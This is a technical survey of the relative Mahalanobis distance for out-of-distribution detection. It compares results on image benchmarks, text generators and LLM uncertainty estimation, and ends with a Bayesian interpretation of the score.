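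With ResNets, the subtraction improved both near-OOD and far-OOD detection on all four datasets. The near-OOD gain over MD was 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 22 points on the others. The far-OOD gains were smaller, at 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 to 14 points on the others. Removing noise seems to have helped more than losing signal hurt. RMD's scores also varied less between training runs. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD score had a standard deviation of 0.3 points with RMD, compared with 2.4 with MD.

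RMD's gains over MD were large partly because MD did so poorly. On ImageNet-1K, MD was barely better than guessing at near-OOD detection, and RMD was one point above MSP. On ImageNet-200, RMD was below MSP for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The first experiments had shown the same pattern, with large gains over MD and small ones over MSP.

RMD's rank among methods applied to an already trained classifier depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 it had the highest far-OOD score, even though it was designed for near-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, thirteen of these methods had higher far-OOD scores than RMD, and ASH beat it by more than nine points.

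ViM, one of the thirteen, reached 92.7% on far-OOD images and 72.1% on near-OOD images, while RMD reached 86.4% and 77.0%. So there is a trade-off when RMD is compared with a detector that uses the kind of directions RMD discards.

### A vision transformer and the number of classes

The subtraction hardly changed the ImageNet-1K results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The near-OOD AUROC rose from about 79% to 80%, and the far-OOD AUROC stayed at 92.6%. Moving from the ResNet-50 to the transformer raised the near-OOD AUROC by about 24 points for MD and 3 for RMD. Zhang and colleagues remark that RMD suits transformers much better than ResNets, but the transformer improved MD even more.

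The number of classes is a possible explanation. On ImageNet-1K, the subtraction cancels about half of the directions in the ResNet-50's feature space but need not cancel any of the transformer's, so one would expect a smaller effect on the transformer. However, the two networks differ in far more than the number of features.

The ResNet results count against this explanation. RMD can use at most 2% of the directions on CIFAR-10, 19% on CIFAR-100, 39% on ImageNet-200 and 49% on ImageNet-1K. If the effect depended mainly on how many directions cancel, it should be largest on CIFAR-10 and shrink as that percentage rises, but it was smallest on CIFAR-10 and about equal on the other three datasets. This isn't a clean test either, because the datasets also differ in difficulty and MD already worked fairly well on CIFAR-10. A better test would keep the classes fixed and vary the network, as Bitterwolf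 and colleagues did.

### Known objects in the "novel" images

Bitterwolf and colleagues set out to fix test sets in which many of the images used as novel inputs for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. Some categories overlapped, such as "hayfield" in the Places collection and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the known object was in the background, or a picture labeled "striped" showed a zebra.

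In a check of 400 random images from each of the common test sets, with unclear cases left out, known objects appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 25.6% from Textures and 41.6% from SSB-hard. Only the iNaturalist plants (2.5%) and OpenImage-O (4.9%) were nearly free of them.

Such a test counts it as an error when a detector correctly treats a zebra as familiar, so a weaker detector that fails to recognise the zebra gains points. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 33.2 points with MD and 25.6 with MSP. The old test sets had therefore understated MD's advantage over MSP on this network.

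The contamination also affects OpenOOD v1.5, because SSB-hard is half of its near-OOD score for ImageNet. Suppose a detector perfectly separates truly novel images from familiar ones but scores the contaminated 41.6% like familiar images. It would get only half of the comparisons involving those images right, so its AUROC on SSB-hard would be 58.4% + 20.8% = 79.2%. Even with a perfect score on NINCO, its near-OOD average would be just under 90%. Contamination therefore explains part of the gap between RMD's 77% and a perfect score.

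### What NINCO found across 26 models

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 64 classes. More than half are animals, plants and other organisms from the Species collection, and the others include foods, household objects and a few scenes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image themselves and discarded any that were ambiguous, using a classifier's five best guesses as a reminder of the thousand ImageNet classes.

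They then tested 26 classifiers, all with the same thousand classes. They computed each one's FPR95 separately on every NINCO class and averaged the 64 results, so a class with 31 images counts as much as one with 176. The table shows a selection. Every network was trained last on ImageNet-1K, even if it had first been trained on other data.

| Network | Earlier training data | MSP | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
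| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 51.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% |
| ViT-B | None | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B | CLIP (OpenAI) | 64.9% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP (OpenAI), then ImageNet-12k | 48.8% | 57.7% | 48.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 47.2% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k | 67.8% | 50.0% | 45.1% |
| BiT | None | 78.8% | 83.5% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.4% | 85.9% | 69.5% |

RMD had a lower FPR95 than MD on 24 of the 26 models. The other two were vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and one of them, combined with MD, was the best detector in the study. Averaged over all 26 models, FPR95 was 61.2% with MD and 54.7% with RMD. RMD beat MSP on 22 models, compared with 15 for MD. RMD's lead over MD was slightly smaller by AUROC, which was higher with RMD on 20 models and lower on five.

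The first four rows of the table are the most useful for the question about the number of classes. These networks have the same architecture, 768 features and a thousand classes, but the effect of the subtraction ranges from 3.7 points worse to 9.3 points better. Only their training differs, so neither the number of classes nor the architecture can explain this variation. No direction has to cancel completely in these networks, so the gains must come from directions that the subtraction only weakens.

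The OpenOOD result is consistent with this pattern. Like the ViT-B in the second row, the OpenOOD transformer was trained only on ImageNet-1K and classified 81.1% of the test images correctly. RMD raised the ViT-B's AUROC on NINCO from 86.5% to 87.3%, about the same small gain as in OpenOOD. A transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k would probably have shown a small loss.

MD's error rate is a better guide to whether RMD will help than the number of classes is. On the four models where MD accepted more than 80% of the novel images, RMD lowered that share by 9 to 19 percentage points. RMD did worse than MD only on the two models where MD accepted fewer than a third. This pattern across 26 models does not explain why RMD helps, and measuring MD's error rate requires novel images to test on.

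The results also vary widely between kinds of image, which the averages don't show. With the ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, MD accepted 35% of the cupcakes and RMD accepted 84%. With the pre-trained ConvNeXt-B, switching from MD to RMD again raised the share of cupcakes accepted, from 11% to 40%, but lowered the share of shuttlecocks from 84% to 18% and of fire extinguishers from 74% to 26%. Cupcakes may differ from the known classes mainly in directions that separate those classes poorly, though nobody seems to have checked.

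Both distances missed most images from some novel classes. On the ViT-B, MD accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, often matching them to sea lions, and RMD accepted 97%. MD accepted 84% of the donuts, which the network confused with bagels, and RMD accepted 88%. A similar transformer trained to recognise all the ImageNet-21k classes identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so the features do not seem to be the only obstacle to detecting them.

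A simpler score, which needs no covariance matrix, had a lower FPR95 than RMD on 15 of the 26 models, including the ResNet-50 (62.1% against 69.5%). It computes the cosine similarity between the input's feature vector and each class mean, applies a softmax to these similarities, and takes the largest value as the confidence.

### Black, white and noisy images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 "unit tests" from artificial images that any detector should reject, such as random noise, stripes and plain colours. Each test has 400 images, and a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of them. A dead camera or a covered lens could produce some of these inputs.

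MD and RMD each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 models. The table gives the number of failures for five models, including some of the better ones.

| Network | Earlier training data | MSP | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-B | None | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | ImageNet-21k | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| BiT | None | 8 | 0 | 2 |

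Many of the failures were total. For example, on the pre-trained ConvNeXt-B, both distances accepted every black image and every white image, while MSP rejected them all. The network represents all black images alike, so a detector will accept either all of them or none.

Sometimes the subtraction itself caused the failure. On the ViT-B without pretraining, MD rejected every black image and every white image, while RMD accepted them all. The same happened with white images on the EfficientNetV2-M. The OpenOOD averages do not show these far-OOD losses because the benchmark's far-OOD sets for ImageNet consist of photographs.

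The most striking case is the BiT network without pretraining, where choosing between the two distances by noise images alone would have meant picking the worse one for photographs. MD passed all 17 noise tests but accepted 83.5% of the NINCO photographs. RMD improved the result on photographs by 19 points but failed two of the noise tests, accepting 15.5% of the images with shuffled pixels and 12% of a blurred version.

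A separate check for blank images would be easy to add but would not cover every failure. The cosine score failed several tests on only seven models, which suggests that the feature vector's length contributes to the problem. Müller and Hein later found that normalising the features fixes much of it.

### Medical images and later comparisons

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) extends this kind of benchmark to medical images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that scores computed from features outperformed those computed from the classifier's output. They contrast this with an earlier medical benchmark in which no score beat MSP across every source of failure. MD and RMD both use features, so the result favours feature-based scores in general but does not show which of the two is better.

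On ordinary photographs, RMD has generally ranked above MD with ResNets and most other networks. The ImageNet-21k transformers are the clear exception. ASH's lead over RMD is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, the two best methods on the ResNet-50, both performed much worse on transformers.

Even with one architecture, detector rankings can change with the training recipe. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. No detector was best for every recipe.

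Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore tried to predict which detectors would suit a given network from eight measurements of its training features. One measurement compares the within-class and between-class covariances, which also set RMD's weights. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 convolutional networks and applied it to ResNet-18 models without using any novel images. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, its shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%.

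RMD no longer ranks first on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses the OpenOOD protocol and its published ResNet-18 models, so its scores are comparable with those above. The method groups the training images of each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster. To score a new input, it counts the features that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class.

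| Score on CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RMD | 80.2% | 82.9% |
| Boxes, features before the output layer only | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| Boxes, with two further layers per block | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| Boxes, with three further layers per block | 77.1% | 90.0% |

The boxes did about as well as RMD when they used only the features just before the output layer. Adding earlier layers, which respond to simple properties such as edges, colours and textures, produced the large far-OOD gain but lowered near-OOD performance by two to three points. On CIFAR-10, the version with two additional layers beat RMD by 0.9 points on near-OOD images and 2.3 points on far-OOD images.

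## Text generation and language models, 2022 to 2025

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) works the same way on text classifiers as on image classifiers, but there is less evidence for text. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) compared eight detectors on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text transformer, but included neither the RMD nor the plain Mahalanobis distance (MD). It therefore can't show whether fine-tuning typically removes the RMD's lead over MD on text, as it did on CLINC. In one of the benchmark's near-OOD tests, the network was trained on seven categories of news headlines, and the detectors had to flag headlines from ten others. The best detector, based on distance to nearby training examples, reached an AUROC of 80.1%, compared with 74.2% for the maximum softmax probability.

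Baran and colleagues found changes of domain especially hard to detect, for example when a network trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative receives restaurant reviews. The RMD would probably struggle too, because with two classes it can use only one direction in feature space.

### A background from a general corpus

A model that summarises or translates has no classes, so one Gaussian describes all of its training data. A background Gaussian fitted to the same data would be identical, so the RMD would be zero for every input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore fitted the foreground Gaussian to the task's data and the background Gaussian to a much broader collection of text.

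The summarisation model was PEGASUS, a transformer fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC News articles with short summaries. Its background data came from C4, a large collection of English web pages. The translation model was a smaller transformer trained on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a translation competition. Its background data was ParaCrawl, a set of sentence pairs from the web. Each Gaussian was fitted to 10,000 examples for summarisation and 100,000 for translation.

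Both models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The input embedding $z$ is the average of the encoder's last-layer token vectors, and the output embedding $w$ is the average of the decoder's. The input score is the distance from $z$ to the foreground Gaussian minus its distance to the background Gaussian. It can be computed before the model writes anything. The output score is computed the same way from $w$, with its own two Gaussians.

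For the output score, the foreground Gaussian describes human-written summaries or translations, while the background Gaussian describes texts that the model generates from the general corpus, so the method doesn't need reference summaries of web pages. Ren and colleagues also expected the generated texts to have more of the flaws that unfamiliar inputs cause, which would increase the contrast with good outputs.

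### Detecting new domains

The natural baseline for a text generator is perplexity, which is high if the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. The table shows part of the results, with BBC articles as the familiar data in the first four rows and WMT15 sentences in the rest.

| New data (AUROC) | Perplexity | MD, input | RMD, input | MD, output | RMD, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
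| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Stories from Reddit | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Casual dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| News sentences from 2014 | 57.0% | 53.4% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 78.6% |
| Medical texts | 36.3% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 84.5% |
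| The Koran | 65.7% | 73.7% | 95.7% | 83.8% | 93.9% |
| Legal texts | 39.2% | 51.1% | 38.9% | 48.2% | 35.5% |

RMD beat MD everywhere except on the legal texts. In summarisation, the gain was large for inputs from other news publishers and small for Reddit stories and dialogues, which MD already detected well. The gain was also small for outputs. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries look very different from the reference summaries, which makes them easy to detect.

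Perplexity was worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be very predictable but useless as a summary.

Comparing RMD with MD is less fair here than it was for classifiers, because RMD uses a general corpus, which provides information about other kinds of text that MD lacks. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups RMD with supervised detectors, which learn from examples outside the task.

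With examples of general text, one can also train a classifier to distinguish it from task data. Ren and colleagues tried logistic regression on the same embeddings. It reached 99.7% on CNN and Daily Mail inputs, compared with 82.8% for the RMD. The two methods are closely related, because the RMD is a linear score like logistic regression's when the two covariances are equal. But logistic regression gave similar scores to other publishers' news and to dialogues, while the RMD placed the news between the BBC articles and the dialogues. That ordering helps a developer who wants to keep summarising other publishers' news but reject text that isn't news.

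The legal texts were arguably familiar to the model. About 48.8% of their distinct words occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training domain. The model also translated them better than any other test set. They scored 0.78 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the held-out sentences.

The choice of background affected the results somewhat, though Ren and colleagues judged the method robust to it. Replacing ParaCrawl with single sentences from C4 raised the input AUROC on one set of news discussions from 86.6% to 91.6% and lowered it on the legal texts from 38.9% to 26.9%.

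### When a far input looks familiar

For a classifier, the background Gaussian is at least as wide as the class Gaussians in every direction, so an input's RMD cannot fall without limit as the input moves away from the training data. This limit is not guaranteed when the background is fitted to a general corpus, because the background Gaussian may then be narrower than the task Gaussian in some directions.

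Take one direction in which both Gaussians have a mean of 0, the foreground has a variance of 4 and the background has a variance of 1. An input displaced by 10 has a foreground distance of 100/4 = 25 and a background distance of 100/1 = 100, so its RMD is

$$25-100=-75.$$

An input at the mean has an RMD of 0, so the distant input looks more familiar than the centre of the training data. At a displacement of 20, the RMD falls to −300. MD is 25 for the first distant input and 100 for the second, and would flag both.

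Different means can cause the same failure even if the variances are equal. Suppose both variances are 1, the foreground mean is 0 and the background mean is 2. The score at position $t$ is then $t^2-(t-2)^2=4t-4$, which is −4 at the foreground mean and −44 at $t=-10$. An input far from the training data, on the side away from the general corpus, is therefore scored as more familiar than the foreground mean itself. Logistic regression has the same weakness because its score is also linear.

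A broad corpus should be wider than the task data in most directions, but text length can offset this. Averages over many tokens tend to vary less than averages over a few, so a background of whole web pages could be narrower than a foreground of single sentences. Ren and colleagues used documents as the background for the summariser and sentences for the translator, which reduces this risk. They did not report how the two covariances compared, but the AUROCs above 99% on Reddit stories and dialogues show that the problem had little effect on those inputs.

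Directions in which the background is too narrow are easy to detect. After the features are rescaled so that the foreground has variance 1 in every direction, each eigenvalue of the background covariance below 1 corresponds to such a direction. Also flagging inputs with a high MD would catch the distant inputs in both examples.

### Deciding when to withhold an output

A model trained on BBC articles can often summarise CNN articles well enough, so rejecting every unfamiliar input would discard usable outputs. Ren and colleagues therefore studied selective generation, in which the system shows an output only if it is likely to be good.

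One method combines perplexity and the RMD by converting each score to a percentile rank and adding the two ranks. For example, an output at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for the RMD gets a sum of 125. The system withholds the outputs with the highest sums. This rule requires no training and did about as well as linear regression on the scores.

The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and output quality, with signs chosen so that higher is better. For summaries, quality is the median of three crowd workers' ratings, and the distances use output embeddings. For translations, quality is the BLEURT score, and the distances use input embeddings.

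| Score | BBC summaries | Summaries from all datasets | Familiar translations | Translations from all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| MD | 0.106 | 0.384 | −0.081 | 0.007 |
| RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Perplexity and RMD combined | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

On familiar BBC articles, the RMD was almost useless for telling good summaries from bad ones, and perplexity did much better. The RMD became useful once the data included other domains, where summary quality dropped. The average human rating was 0.70 out of 1 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for dialogues. Perplexity became less informative on the unfamiliar data, with a correlation of only 0.068 on the dialogues, so the two scores complement each other.

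The background correction made almost no difference to the summarisation result (0.384 for MD and 0.385 for RMD over all the data). It made a large difference in translation, because MD had almost no correlation with quality there.

With the combined score, the summariser withheld outputs for Reddit stories and dialogues first. It kept nearly all summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was withholding about 30% of all outputs. For translation, RMD alone was better than perplexity only when the system withheld more than 65% of its outputs.

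### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers are different tasks. A large language model can answer an ordinary question incorrectly, and the legal texts show that text from a new domain can be easy to translate. The tasks overlap if the model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) tested MD and RMD on the second task. They ranked a model's answers by uncertainty, removed the most uncertain ones step by step, and measured the quality of the rest. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is the improvement over random removal divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would give. It is 1 for a perfect uncertainty score and 0 for a random one.

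The table compares the distances with sequence probability, the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer. The distances use the outputs of the decoder's last layer, averaged over the generated tokens.

| Model and tasks (mean PRR) | Sequence probability | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable LM 2 12B, question answering | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B, question answering | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
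| Stable LM 2 12B, summarising and translating | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B, summarising and translating | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both distances were hardly better than chance, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they were worse than chance, with a PRR of −0.14 for both models. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, where the RMD scored 0.29 with Stable LM and 0.39 with Mistral. Sequence probability scored higher on GSM8k, with 0.35 and 0.47.

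These results are consistent with the RMD's success at detecting new domains. Vashurin and colleagues fitted the density-based scores to training examples from the benchmark datasets, so most test questions were familiar. Ren and colleagues had also found that the RMD was almost uncorrelated with quality on familiar articles.

The small training sample may have worsened the results. The benchmark reserved 1,000 examples per dataset for such methods, while Mistral 7B has 4,096 features per token. A covariance matrix estimated from so few averaged vectors has no inverse without adjustment.

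### What averaging over tokens hides

Another possible cause is fitting one Gaussian to averaged token vectors. *Rainproof* (2022) argues that a single Gaussian works poorly for text generation because the embeddings form several clusters. A detector for a text classifier can fit one Gaussian to each class, but a generator has no class labels to separate the clusters, so the overall mean may lie in an empty region between them.

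Averaging token features can also erase the difference between two texts. In a toy example by Hofmann and colleagues, each text has two tokens, each with two features. A familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while a novel text has one near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them.

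The AP-OOD detector replaces the plain average with several weighted averages and learns the weights from familiar texts. In a repeat of the XSum experiment, MD reached an AUROC of 69.0% on CNN and Daily Mail inputs, while AP-OOD reached 97.5% without using any general text. Over four new datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 39.7% with MD to 4.7% with AP-OOD.

Hofmann and colleagues also trained the detectors on up to 10,000 C4 documents. AP-OOD had a higher AUROC than both the RMD and logistic regression at every sample size. Small samples put the RMD at a disadvantage because it must estimate a full covariance matrix from them.

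In translation, outside text may help more than better averaging. Over the eight new datasets that both teams used, AP-OOD without outside text had an average AUROC of 74.8% on input embeddings, while RMD with ParaCrawl averaged 83.0% in the experiments of Ren and colleagues. The two teams trained their translation models separately, but the comparison is reasonable because their MD averages were similar (71.0% and 69.4%).

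The MD results for summaries differ much more. On the outputs for CNN and Daily Mail articles, Hofmann and colleagues measured an AUROC of 62.7% with MD, whereas Ren and colleagues measured 94.4% in 2022. This may be because Hofmann and colleagues seem to have fitted the Gaussian to generated summaries, while Ren and colleagues used human-written ones.

### Measuring the distance of each token

A simpler way to keep information about individual tokens is to compute a distance for each one and average the distances afterwards. For an answer with $T$ token vectors $g_i$ and average $\bar g$, multiplying out the distances gives

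$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathrm{MD}(g_i)=\mathrm{MD}(\bar g)+\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}(g_i-\bar g)^T\Sigma^{-1}(g_i-\bar g).$$

The last term measures how the tokens of one answer spread around their own average, which the older score does not include. Also, the foreground covariance $\Sigma$ now describes single tokens instead of averages.

This is enough to solve the toy example. Its features have a standard deviation of 0.1 around their centres, so the familiar tokens have a variance of 2.01 along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and 0.01 across it. The average token distance is 2 for familiar texts and about 201 for novel ones.

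Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, used token distances to detect wrong answers. The training set of a general-purpose language model is huge and usually secret, so fitting a Gaussian to it would be impractical. Closeness to that data also would not make an answer reliable, because the model may perform badly on parts of it.

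Their method therefore starts with prompts that have known good answers. The language model answers each prompt, and the method keeps only the tokens of good answers. For short questions, multiple-choice questions and maths problems, a good answer must match the reference exactly. For longer texts, it must score above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement. The method then fits a separate foreground Gaussian to the kept tokens at each layer of the model. The RMD version also fits a background Gaussian at each layer to all the tokens the model generates for prompts from a general dataset.

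With this selection, a low score now means that an answer resembles earlier good answers, which is more closely related to whether it is right. The selection raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Distances computed from averaged vectors again had a PRR close to or below zero on most datasets. Token distances did better in almost every case and usually worked best at the middle layers, but for Gemma the last layer was best on dialogue summaries and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

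No single layer was always best, so the researchers added a supervised step. They split the training data in two, fitted the Gaussians to one part, and computed the average token distance at every layer for each answer in the other part. Distances at different layers are strongly correlated, so they used principal component analysis to reduce the distances to ten combinations. They then trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from these ten numbers. Finally, they refitted the Gaussians to all the training data.

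The table compares this method with and without the background term on Llama. Each row gives the average rank among the six variants over 16 tests on eleven datasets (lower is better), the number of tests that the RMD version won, and the PRR on TruthfulQA.

| Variant | Rank, MD | Rank, RMD | Tests won by RMD | TruthfulQA, MD | TruthfulQA, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances only | 4.75 | 3.69 | 12 | 0.230 | 0.251 |
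| Distances and sequence probability, combined by rank | 4.56 | 2.94 | 13 | 0.289 | 0.308 |
| Sequence probability as an extra input to the regression | 2.50 | 2.56 | 8 | 0.361 | 0.353 |

The background term helped in the first two variants and made no overall difference in the third, although Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all of them. Its effect also depended on the dataset. With distances only, it raised the PRR from 0.385 to 0.542 on SciQ's science questions but lowered it from 0.623 to 0.504 on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, adding sequence probability to the regression helped more than adding the background term.

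Both RMD versions that used sequence probability ranked ahead of twelve existing methods on Llama, including sequence probability alone. They added 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that compare several sampled answers added 315% to 700%.

The method can also check single claims within a longer text. On claims generated by Mistral 7B, the regression on RMD features detected false ones with an AUROC of 64.7%, compared with 62.0% for the probability of the claim's tokens. Claim-conditioned probability, a score based on whether likely alternative words would change the claim's meaning, reached 71.6%, and combining it with the RMD by rank raised the AUROC to 75.0%.

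The regression is itself sensitive to unfamiliar data. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on every dataset except the one they tested on, the version with sequence probability as an extra input fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA. The version that combined the scores by rank fell only from 0.308 to 0.283, about the same as sequence probability alone (0.277), which needs no training.

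## 2025: the score as the probability of a new class

An input with a relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) of 5.7 ranks as more novel than one with an RMD of 3, but the scores don't give the probability that either input belongs to an unknown class. In 2025, Linderman and colleagues showed that the RMD closely approximates such a probability under the Dirichlet process mixture, a model that statisticians have studied since the 1970s. The final version of their paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

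### A mixture with room for new classes

A mixture model treats data as coming from several clusters, each with its own distribution. An ordinary mixture has a fixed number of clusters, so every new input has to belong to one of them, just as a softmax classifier has to pick a known class, whereas a Dirichlet process mixture doesn't fix the number. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) explains it with a restaurant that has infinitely many tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people sitting there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to a constant, $\alpha$.

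The customers stand for inputs and the tables for classes. After $N$ inputs, the next one belongs to a new class with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+N)$, which shrinks as $N$ grows but never reaches zero.

These probabilities do not yet depend on the input. To account for its feature vector $z$, we multiply each probability by the density of $z$ under that class. Known class $k$, with $N_k$ training inputs, gets the weight $N_k\,p_k(z)$, and a new class gets the weight $\alpha\,p_{\text{new}}(z)$.

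*Bayesian Nonexhaustive Learning for Online Discovery and Modeling of Emerging Classes* (Dundar, Akova and colleagues, 2012) used this model to look for new pathogens. *Salmonella* alone has over 2,400 known varieties and bacteria mutate quickly, so no training set can cover them all. The basic rule assigns a sample to a new class if that class has a larger weight than every known class. The sample then starts a cluster that later samples can join, and a fast-growing cluster may be the beginning of an outbreak.

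Linderman and colleagues instead add up the weights of all the known classes and divide by the weight of the new one, which gives the odds that the input is familiar. With $\bar N$ for the average class size, the logarithm of these odds is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{known})}{P(\text{new})}=\tilde C(z)-\log\frac{\alpha}{\bar N},\qquad \tilde C(z)=\log\sum_{k}\frac{N_k}{\bar N}\,\frac{p_k(z)}{p_{\text{new}}(z)}.$$

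The score $\tilde C$ is high for familiar inputs, so it runs in the opposite direction to the RMD.

### Where the background Gaussian comes from

In the simplest version, which Linderman and colleagues call the tied model, every class is a Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$. The class means follow another Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $S$. An input from a new class varies both because its class mean is unknown and because the input deviates from that mean. The two covariances add, so $p_{\text{new}}$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $S+\Sigma$.

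Now set $S$ to the observed spread of the known class means, the between-class covariance $B$. The new-class Gaussian then has the covariance $B+\Sigma$, which is the total covariance $\Sigma_0$ of the training data. This is exactly the RMD's background Gaussian. If each class also has many training inputs, there is little doubt about its mean, and $p_k$ is almost the same as the class Gaussian in the RMD. For classes of equal size, this leads to

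$$\tilde C(z)\approx-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{RMD}(z)+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

$\tilde C$ still differs from the RMD because it sums over all the classes, while the RMD uses only the nearest. A sum of $K$ positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times as large, so their logarithms differ by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The difference reaches $\log K$ only for an input that fits every class equally well. For an input halfway between two classes and far from the rest, it is $\log 2$, or 0.7.

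The formal proposition makes a different choice, $S=\Sigma_0$. The new-class covariance is then $\Sigma_0+\Sigma$, which counts the spread within classes twice. This is close to $\Sigma_0$ only if the class means are so widely spread that $\Sigma$ is tiny by comparison. Under that condition, and with many inputs in each of several equally large classes, Linderman and colleagues prove that the two sides of the formula differ by at most $\log K$ plus a small error, with high probability. (The proposition prints the constant at twice its correct size. That doesn't affect the ranking, but it would distort the probabilities.)

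The condition on the class means is very strict, because the proof requires it to hold in every direction. The proposition doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 network, because $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ are equal in the 503 directions that cancel. The tied model's AUROC was still within 0.01 points of the RMD's on both CIFAR datasets, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The match is closer than the proposition suggests because Linderman and colleagues set $S$ to the covariance of the class means in these experiments.

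These scores come from rescaled features. On the raw CIFAR-10 features, the tied model scored 93.2% on far-OOD images and the RMD 92.2%. Rescaling shouldn't affect either score, so the discrepancy between the raw and rescaled results probably comes from numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix.

### A threshold with a meaning

The formula turns an RMD into a probability once someone chooses $\alpha$. A new class is more likely than all the known ones together when, ignoring the gap between the sum and the maximum,

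$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)>\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}+2\log\frac{\bar N}{\alpha}.$$

If the earlier two-feature network has 1,000 training inputs in each of its two classes and $\alpha=100$, the prior probability of a new class, before seeing the input, is 100/2,100, or 4.8%, and the threshold is 7.1. Increasing $\alpha$ to $1{,}000$ raises the prior probability to 33% and lowers the threshold to 2.5.

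| Point | MD | RMD | P(known), α = 100 | P(known), α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fits the pattern of the first class | 1.1 | −0.6 | 98% | 83% |
| B, breaks the pattern | 10 | 5.7 | 67% | 17% |
| C, far away at (8, 10) | 100 | −0.9 | 98% | 85% |

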